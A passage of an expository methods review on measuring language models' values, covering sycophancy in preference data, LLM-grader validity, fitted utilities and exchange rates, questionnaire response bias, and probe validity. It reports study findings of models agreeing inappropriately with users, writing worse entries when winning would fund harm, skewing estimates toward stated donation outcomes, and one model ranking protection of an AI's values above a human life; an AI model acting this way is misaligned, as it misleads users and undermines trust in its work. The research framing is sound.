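*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study led by researchers at Meta, applied this distinction to preference data. Its grader, a prompted language model, first classifies each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or religion, or unverifiable. The grader then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A fixed rule combines the two judgments and flags *inappropriate agreement* if the response fails to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

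The Meta team applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who compare responses on a public website. Community Alignment contains choices among four responses by annotators in five countries, which the team split into pairs. The table shows how often the preferred response was more validating than the other, and how often it was less so:

| Dataset | More validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap |
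|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

On average, people slightly preferred validation, though hardly at all in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, where agreement was appropriate, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 4 points in Community Alignment.

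When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena gap is larger than the one for valid factual claims in the same dataset, so the preference for validation was not always strongest where validation was harmless. Dividing the data differently can also reverse the signs. For invalid claims by users who seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Some of these subsets may contain only a little over 100 pairs, which is too few to distinguish a gap of 2 or 3 points from zero.

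For inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrink to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. The Meta team reads this as further evidence that the preference for sycophancy is weak, but gaps of this kind shrink whenever ties become more common. In about 85% of HH-RLHF pairs, the two responses had the same flag. In the remaining pairs, people chose the inappropriately agreeing response about 58% of the time, nearly the same as the corresponding 59% for validation in general. In Chatbot Arena, the figures are 55% and 59%, and in Community Alignment both are close to 50%.

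In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two responses challenged the user without good reason, people chose the other about three quarters of the time. This preference is reasonable, but if a label records only whether a response agrees with the user, we can't tell it from a taste for flattery.

Unlike the earlier regression, the new figures compare preferred and rejected responses without holding anything else fixed, so a validating response may have been preferred because it was clearer or more detailed.

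The later study narrows the claim that human preference data reward sycophancy. A preference for responses that match the user's beliefs does not show a general taste for flattery, because some of the agreement was deserved and the size of the preference depends on who is choosing and how. However, in HH-RLHF, the dataset used in the original regression, the preferred responses do lean towards unwarranted agreement. The Meta results also do not affect the misconception test of the reward model.

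Neither study measures how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from such data. The Meta team did not train a model on the preferences it graded, and the Anthropic team found that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Even from a dataset in which people mostly reward warranted agreement, a model could learn to agree without learning when agreement is warranted, and so become sycophantic.

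### When a language model assigns the labels

Both studies used a language model to score thousands of responses, as most concept regressions on text now do. Researchers normally check these scores by comparing a sample of them with human labels. Pita argues that this check establishes reliability but not validity, since a model can agree with people by responding to something that is only correlated with the property.

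People and models can also make the same mistake. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged whether the couple were attracted to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but neither correlated at more than about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both gave lower ratings when the transcript contained negative words, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Exchanging details is only a rough measure of attraction, and all the correlations are low, but a researcher who checked only whether the model agreed with the raters would have overestimated the accuracy of its ratings.

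An overall agreement figure can also hide errors that favour some groups. In another study that Pita describes, four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 labels, the best model's errors were related to who was speaking. On low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, to create a pattern that was not in the interviews. A smaller model trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one label. In a concept regression, errors like these are more dangerous than random ones because averaging repeated labels from the same model would not remove them.

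The wording of the prompt can affect labels as much as the choice of model. Pita reports that, on one set of texts, a model found appeals to authority 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people once the prompt included worked examples. The same kinds of rewording hardly affected labels for care, which suggests that a labeller can be reliable for one concept but not for another.

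The Meta team checked its grader more carefully than most. The grader matched the majority label of three human judges on 92% of 299 responses. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the human majority did not, so the grader applies a somewhat broader definition. The judges were study authors and had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, which probably made the human standard look clearer than it is. On a second set of 99 responses, the grader matched expert labels 93% of the time.

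The results were less clear on the preference data, where two other language models graded the same responses. Pairs of graders gave the same label for inappropriate agreement on 71% to 78% of responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. It was only 0.29 to 0.41 when graders judged which of two responses was more validating. If the graders made independent errors at similar rates, these figures would imply a reliability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, lower than the 0.6 in the example with T and N. All three graders found a positive gap in every dataset, so the direction of the average result seems secure. But a regression that used one grader's labels alongside labels for warmth and truthfulness could easily attribute the effect of one concept to another.

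Another of the Meta team's experiments shows that a language model can change a concept's meaning. The team asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness told the grader to reward responses that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position". Even a grader that followed them perfectly could produce a score with poor discriminant validity, because it would give low marks to a supportive reply that corrected the user.

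The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rewards from a language model that followed these instructions, and trained other copies using instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 6 percentage points higher with the supportiveness instructions than with their opposite. The difference was positive for all 20 values and averaged 3 points, but the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another 20 values, chosen at random, gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a misleading score can influence training, but not how often this happens.

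One way to address these problems is to break the concept into smaller questions. Pita proposes asking a model several yes-or-no questions derived from the definition, requiring it to quote the passage behind each answer, and combining the answers by a stated rule. The Meta grader similarly judges the user's claim separately from the response. The separate judgments made its errors traceable, and most came from confusing neighbouring types of response, such as implicit and explicit validation.

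Smaller questions make mistakes easier to find, but a model can still answer each one for the wrong reason. Pita combines the answers by regressing human labels on them, and suggests revising a question that is essential according to the theory if its weight is near zero. But when two questions are strongly correlated, a weight near zero may be uninformative about either one.

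## Do the outputs being explained express values at all?

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to choose between pairs of drugs and always lists the safer drug first. If the model always picks the first option, a regression on safety will predict every choice and give safety a large coefficient, although safety had no influence. The regression omits the option's position, which is unlikely to be on anyone's list of concepts because it is a feature of the question and not of the drugs. Questionnaires have a similar problem, since a model may tend to give high numbers regardless of the question. The outputs can therefore reveal little about values even when the scores for the concepts are perfect.

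### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices fit a single scale of value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

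From the answers they estimated two numbers for each outcome, a mean utility μ and a variance σ². Their formula, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats every choice as if the model drew a utility at random for each option and picked the higher one:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5. If a model picks a parrot over a goldfish 84% of the time, the parrot's mean utility is 1 higher. If it also picks a dog over a parrot 84% of the time, the formula predicts that it will pick the dog over the goldfish 98% of the time. That prediction could easily fail, so a good fit is informative. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs and only 1,000 numbers to estimate, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

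The fitted utilities predicted new choices better for more capable models. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as preferring a dog to a parrot, a parrot to a goldfish and a goldfish to a dog, in under 1% of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the rankings extend beyond answers of "A" or "B".

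A good fit shows that one ranking summarises the choices, but it doesn't show what the ranking is based on. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank a set of entities alphabetically, as a check on their preference rankings. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences. If a model had chosen between pairs alphabetically, its choices would also have fitted a utility scale almost perfectly. To find out what a ranking is based on, researchers have to relate the utilities to concepts. Mazeika and colleagues did this by scoring each outcome for how much power it would give an AI and correlating the scores with the utilities. This analysis has all the problems of correlated, missing and badly measured concepts.

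### Position and context

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) objects that forcing a model to pick one of two options mixes its genuine preferences with other influences. The order of the options is one such influence, and it can be large. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 91.67% of the time.

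Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use position to express indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

The car example supports their explanation, because position mattered only where the two options were plausibly close in value. The improved fit is weaker evidence, because the fit would also improve if the model tended to answer "A" even when it weakly preferred the other option. The 50–50 figure would then hide that preference. Averaging removes the error in the drug example under either explanation, so it is a sensible precaution.

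Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed them after long software-engineering logs. For the two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, reply that these changes leave the task the same. They had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for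 none of the regions when it had no writing task.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on the context as well as the model. This seems to describe the outputs correctly, but it doesn't show that the models' own preferences changed. A person hired to write a Reddit post might also choose what Reddit users would like. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user wants.

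### Exchange rates and prices

The most striking figures in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as the estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues obtained these by estimating the utility of saving different numbers of lives in each country and fitting a curve:

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of (difference in *b* ÷ *a*). With a slope of 0.3 and variances of 0.5, a model that chooses one Japanese life over one American life 75% of the time has an exchange rate of about 10 American lives per Japanese life. At 68%, the rate is about 5. A moderate preference in single choices can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate, and a slight change in those choices can halve it.

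Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates did vary with context, although they defined an exchange rate differently, as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities when "no change" has a utility of zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that gap is chance, since five noisy estimates would differ even if the true ratio were the same in every context. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Claims about how a model orders outcomes are therefore much more secure than claims about how many of one it would trade for another.

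Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested directly whether one utility function could reproduce models' judgments of price. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $400 for a second, and both cost $250, raising the second flight's price by $100 should make the two equally attractive.

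Answers to the two kinds of question often disagreed. Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups and looked for the utilities that best fitted each group. No set of utilities reproduced the average answers in any group for five of the models, or in four of the groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. The error left by the best fit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

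These results are compatible with the good fits in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues mostly fitted answers to one kind of question and needed only the choices to be consistent, while Ford and colleagues required dollar amounts to agree across two kinds of question. The models were also judging on behalf of someone else, so the inconsistencies don't show that the models' own values are unstable. People are inconsistent about prices too, and Ford and colleagues did not ask any people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models did worse.

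### Trait or answering style?

Personality questionnaires check for answering style by mixing *forward-worded* items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with *reverse-worded* items, where it indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-worded and "I keep my cool" is reverse-worded.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate a trait from *response bias*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. They model the answers as:

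answer to a forward item = trait + bias + noise

answer to a reverse item = (2 × midpoint − trait) + bias + noise

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious respondent with a trait of 4 and no bias answers 4 to the forward item and 2 to the reverse one. A respondent with an average trait of 3, the scale's midpoint, and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. The two respondents would get the same score on a questionnaire with only forward items.

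The correlation between respondents' average answers to forward and reverse items shows whether they differ more in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on forward items then score low on reverse items, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both averages then rise together.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 language models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For the five traits the inventory measures, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. They estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. These percentages are calculated from the correlations as (1 + correlation) ÷ 2, so that 0.61 gives 81%, and are therefore not additional evidence.

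Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Some models leaned towards low numbers, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree.

The percentages describe differences between models, and don't mean that 81–90% of any one model's answers come from bias. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, calmness would vary little between models, and bias would dominate the differences even though each model really was calm. That is probably not the main explanation here, because most models' estimated traits were close to the midpoint. Most of the sample is also open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had less bias, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias matched that of the median person. Meyer and colleagues still found more bias in them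 than in the average of all the people's answers, where individual noise averages out.

Response bias can also make a model's answers to items about one trait agree, which researchers usually take as evidence that the items measure something real. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that this agreement in models depended almost entirely on the share of reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. A standard measure of reliability reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with almost no reversed items, but fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. The same problem appeared in choices between gambles. A risk-seeking model should pick the riskier gamble whether it is option A or option B, but many models tended to pick the same letter.

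Balanced wording doesn't remove every answering style. A respondent who wants to look good will deny worrying and claim to keep cool, as a calm person would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's answers shifted towards desirable traits by 0.81 points on average, and that reversing all the items only reduced the shift to 0.38 points. The paper attributes the shift to the model recognising, in effect, that it is taking a personality test. A negative correlation between forward and reverse items is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reading the scores as a trait.

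Stable rankings of models are evidence about values only if the researchers have balanced the positions of the answer options. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios in which both options were defensible but reflected different cultural values. The models kept roughly the same rank order across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This is good evidence that the models differ consistently. However, a fixed preference for one answer position would also be consistent, and Meyer and colleagues found that response biases were stable within a questionnaire.

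### Validating a human scale again for models

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) argues that psychologists' decades of work validating personality scales on people does not carry over to language models, because evidence that a scale is valid supports a particular interpretation of its scores for particular respondents. A scale measures anxiety only if the respondent has anxiety and changes in that anxiety change the score. When a person agrees with "I worry about the future", we already know that people worry about their futures. A model may agree because the words commonly occur together, or because the questionnaire was in its training data.

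Lin calls the proposal a *dual-validity framework* because it combines two questions that psychologists have tended to study separately: what a score means, and whether a study's design supports its conclusions about cause and effect. Research on models often depends on both. If a researcher changes a moral dilemma and the model's answer changes, the answer is both a measure of moral preference and the result of an experiment. Lin describes models that appeared to share human moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. This cast doubt on both the original measurement and any conclusion about what the dilemmas had caused.

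In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) says that the evidence researchers need depends on their claim. Researchers who use a model to label text need to show that the labels are accurate and reliable. If they claim that the model itself has a trait, they also need evidence that the score measures that trait in models. Claims that a model simulates people, or that it thinks as they do, require still more evidence. Lin also says that nobody should compare the average scores of people and models without first showing that the test items work the same way in both. The correlations that Meyer and colleagues found, negative in people and positive in models, suggest that the items often don't.

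Lin's argument places the burden of proof on those who make the claim. It doesn't show that models lack values, a conclusion Meyer and colleagues also warn against. The burden may be lighter for values than for anxiety. If "values honesty" means only that a model reliably favours honest actions, researchers can test the claim without settling whether the model feels anything. They still have to check that the measured value predicts what the model does.

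### Do measured values predict behaviour?

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found only a weak relationship between the values models expressed in survey answers and the actions they preferred in written scenarios. ("Probing" here means questioning the model, not reading its activations.) Didenko and colleagues put the correlations at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, with several negative or not statistically significant, and cite another study that found correlations below 0.3 between values and behaviour in a donation task. Noisy measurement may partly explain these low correlations. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

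Results from economic games are similarly mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from standard one-off choices and then from strategic games. These concerns appeared stronger in the one-off choices, while aversion to inequality was close to zero in both settings. But Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, and estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than in similar experiments with people. Hiding the social context changed the models' choices. The fitted preference apparently depends a good deal on which game the data come from.

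Slama and colleagues found much stronger links. They measured five models' preferences among 72 entities by pairwise choice, and for 36 of the entities they also used direct ranking. The results of the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, and the advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. These correlations are high, but asking which entity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation.

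The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This result is more informative because nobody had asked the models to express preferences by refusing. The correlation could still have another cause, since controversial entities might get both lower rankings and more refusals.

The links were weaker when the models had to do a task well. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn donations for an entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity receiving the donation, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference.

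Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more thoroughly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

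When directly urged to try hard, the models produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so they could have written better. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, beating entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Outcomes can therefore influence quality, even though differences in fitted utility did not. In an online discussion of the test, *do llms have desires*, a reader questioned whether an essay contest could realistically convey that lives were at stake. The reply was that realism was indeed hard to achieve without hinting at the behaviour the researchers were looking for, and that other tasks might be worth trying.

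Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, did find that models' preferences influenced their choices in tasks where they were supposed to ignore them. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to break a tie by picking one of two activities at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they liked.

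In another test, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentioned that an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models gave different estimates when the donation instead required an estimate below the threshold, which is clear evidence that the stated consequences affected the answers. The test gives less direct evidence about values than the leisure test does, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the same kind of behaviour they were explaining. They don't assume that a model pursues these values in other settings.

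In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the essay contest result, but a completed transfer benefits the recipient directly, while a better essay helps only if it wins.

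## Does a probe on activations show what a network values?

If a model's answers depend on the order of the options or the wording of a question, it is natural to use a probe to look inside the network instead. But people draw several different conclusions from a successful probe, and each one needs its own evidence. Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a request is harmful. A researcher might conclude that:

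- harmfulness is *decodable*, meaning that a simple formula can predict it from the activations
- the probe responds to harmfulness itself, and not to something that usually accompanies it, such as violent words
- the model uses this information, so changing it would change the output
- the model favours or disfavours harmful requests

A probe's high accuracy on new requests shows only that harmfulness can be decoded from the activations. Even a model that uses this information may not value avoiding harm. For example, it could use the information to summarize a crime novel accurately.

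### Why a probe's weights can mislead

It is tempting to assume that the activations with the largest weights are the ones that encode the concept. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows why this is wrong, using an example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues on brain imaging in 2014. In its simplest form, a network has two activations:

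activation 1 = concept + noise

activation 2 = the same noise

Activation 2 contains no information about the concept. But subtracting it from activation 1 recovers the concept exactly, so the best probe has weights of 1 and −1. Activation 2 is a *suppressor variable*, which improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another variable. Hoffman's unseen cue got its weight in the same way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model that predicts the disease has to adjust for age by giving it a weight.

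The opposite mistake is also possible, because a probe can give an informative activation a weight of zero, just as the lasso can with a relevant concept. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests the simple remedy of interpreting a fitted model's accuracy and ignoring its weights.

Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into a *pattern*, which describes how each activation varies with the probe's output. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the formula, which for a single concept is:

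pattern = (covariance matrix of the activations × weights) ÷ variance of the probe's output

Suppose the concept and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. Activation 1 then has a variance of 2, activation 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The probe's output also has a variance of 1, so the pattern is:

activation 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

activation 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

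The pattern correctly shows that activation 2 is unrelated to the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the same distinction to language and image models. It calls a probe's weights a *filter*, the direction from which the concept is easiest to predict. It estimates the pattern as the average activations for inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it. On a set of bird images, its results improved steadily as the direction used moved from the filter towards the pattern.

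The pattern removes suppressor variables but doesn't separate correlated concepts. If most harmful requests in the data are also rude, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests will differ partly because of rudeness, and the pattern will include that difference.

Gilg and colleagues found a case in which probe weights alone would have misleadingly suggested that a model stores each character's preferences separately. They trained a separate preference probe for each of seven characters, or *personas*, that one model played. The probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But when they applied a probe trained on one persona to the activations of another, its predictions correlated with the second persona's preferences at about 0.44 on average.

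### Accuracy does not identify the concept

Even a perfectly accurate probe may respond to more than its intended concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves this by comparing two scores, T and T + αN, where T is the target concept, N is a *nuisance* (a different property that may be correlated with it), and α is between 0 and 1. In restaurant reviews, T could be whether the reviewer liked the service and N whether they liked the food. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

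| Liked the service (T) | Liked the food (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't. The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 1 for both scores, however many reviews the researcher tests. But the second score also rises by 0.5 when only the food improves.

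To find out how much this matters in practice, Klein fitted linear probes to two language models, using several methods and layers. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance, for example by changing a review's opinion of the food but not of the service. Klein measured sensitivity as the resulting shift in the probe's score, divided by the average gap between the two target classes. A value of 1 would mean that changing the opinion of the food moves the "service" score as far as changing the opinion of the service does.

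The table shows the range of this measure among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's. The best AUROC was between 0.966 and 0.998 in every case.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
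| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms had much less effect, typically 0.01 to 0.06. One probe for occupation could respond to gender several times as strongly as another that was equally accurate. Checking that a probe responds to its target would not have revealed this difference. All the near-best probes for service responded strongly when the service changed, but their sensitivity to food varied from about −0.1 to 0.9.

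The results for first-person wording suggest that the problem comes mostly from correlations in the training texts. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but the probes still responded to them when Klein chose training texts in which they correlated with sentiment. Without that correlation, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. It remained as high as 0.28 for food with Qwen, apparently because the model represents opinions of food and service in similar directions.

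Klein also found a fairly easy improvement: choose the probe that does best on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree. When the candidates included probes fitted after removing the nuisance's direction from the activations, this reduced the sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.03 for Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.02 for Gemma, with almost no loss of AUROC. For food, it fell from 0.69 to 0.34 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.11 for Gemma. The method can only protect against correlates that the researcher has already thought of.

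The edits were also imperfect. Klein kept only those that two language models judged to have changed the nuisance and nothing else important, which left 41% of the food edits. Two other models judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted edits to words such as "not" had changed the opinion or a fact, or garbled the text. But the probes ranked nearly the same whichever edits Klein included, so faulty edits probably don't explain the differences between them.

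Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes that detect the wrong thing. They first trained standard probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, a network that classifies images. The horse probe, for instance, was trained on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that this probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to tell them from other images without horses. These second probes identified the original objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The second horse probe could do this by detecting fields and fences, or other large animals.

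The weights of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. This is plausible, but the effect may be smaller than the numbers suggest. The standard probe was trained on horses and selected the second probe's training images, so some information about horses reached the second probe indirectly. Some of the misclassified images may also have shared real features of horses, such as four legs. The 74% is still strong evidence that a probe can score well above chance without having found its concept.

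### Untrained networks and control tasks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because the researchers ran a very large number of comparisons and deliberately didn't correct for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs a similar check. If a method finds a concept in a network with random parameters, then finding the concept in a trained network with the same method is not evidence that training put it there.

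The paper tests this with three kinds of probe, comparing each trained network with 100 randomised versions:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks, although the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks at predicting whether a word was a noun, a verb and so on.
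- **Places.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from the names alone. The word representations that enter the language model Pythia-160M already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference was clearly significant.

A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it. If a review contains the word "awful", some trace of the word will remain in the activations, and a probe can learn to use it. The sentiment result therefore means that this probe provides little evidence that BERT computes sentiment rather than passing along the words, though BERT may still have information about sentiment. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero with an untrained version for the same purpose in chess.

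Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to test the probe instead of the network. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "horse" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also learned the arbitrary labels with 95% accuracy, the 97% would be little evidence of how the network represents grammar.

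Control tasks work well for detecting a probe that is too powerful, but not one that responds to a correlated concept. They use arbitrary labels, which have no natural correlates, so the score T + 0.5N could easily pass. Passing also doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

### How a preference readout fell from 95% to 65%

Sometimes researchers test a probe incorrectly. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) examines whether the activations of a small language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, contain information about which of two replies a crowdworker preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset. The paper corrects two earlier versions. In the first version, a small neural network that compared the activations for the two replies picked the preferred one 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

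The 95.2% came from the order of the replies. Kirin had trained the small network with the replies in random order but always put the preferred reply first in the test, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin repeated the test, the network's accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Averaging the network's scores for each pair over both orders cancels the bias and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

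Kirin had originally checked for an order effect by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, but this didn't rule out a constant bonus for the first reply, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Suppose the network rates the wrong reply 0.3 points higher and adds a bonus of 1.26 (the actual average) for the first position. With the correct reply first, the score is 1.26 − 0.3 = 0.96, which is positive and counts as correct. With the replies swapped, the score is 1.26 + 0.3 = 1.56, so the network picks the first reply again, which is now the wrong one.

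The 84.5% accuracy came from the way Kirin divided the data. Each pair of replies produced two rows, one with the preferred reply's activations minus the rejected reply's, and one with the subtraction reversed. The two rows are exact negatives, so a linear probe that gets one right also gets the other right. Kirin had divided the rows at random between training and testing, so the test set contained negatives of training rows. Keeping both rows of each pair in the same set reduced the accuracy to 61.5%.

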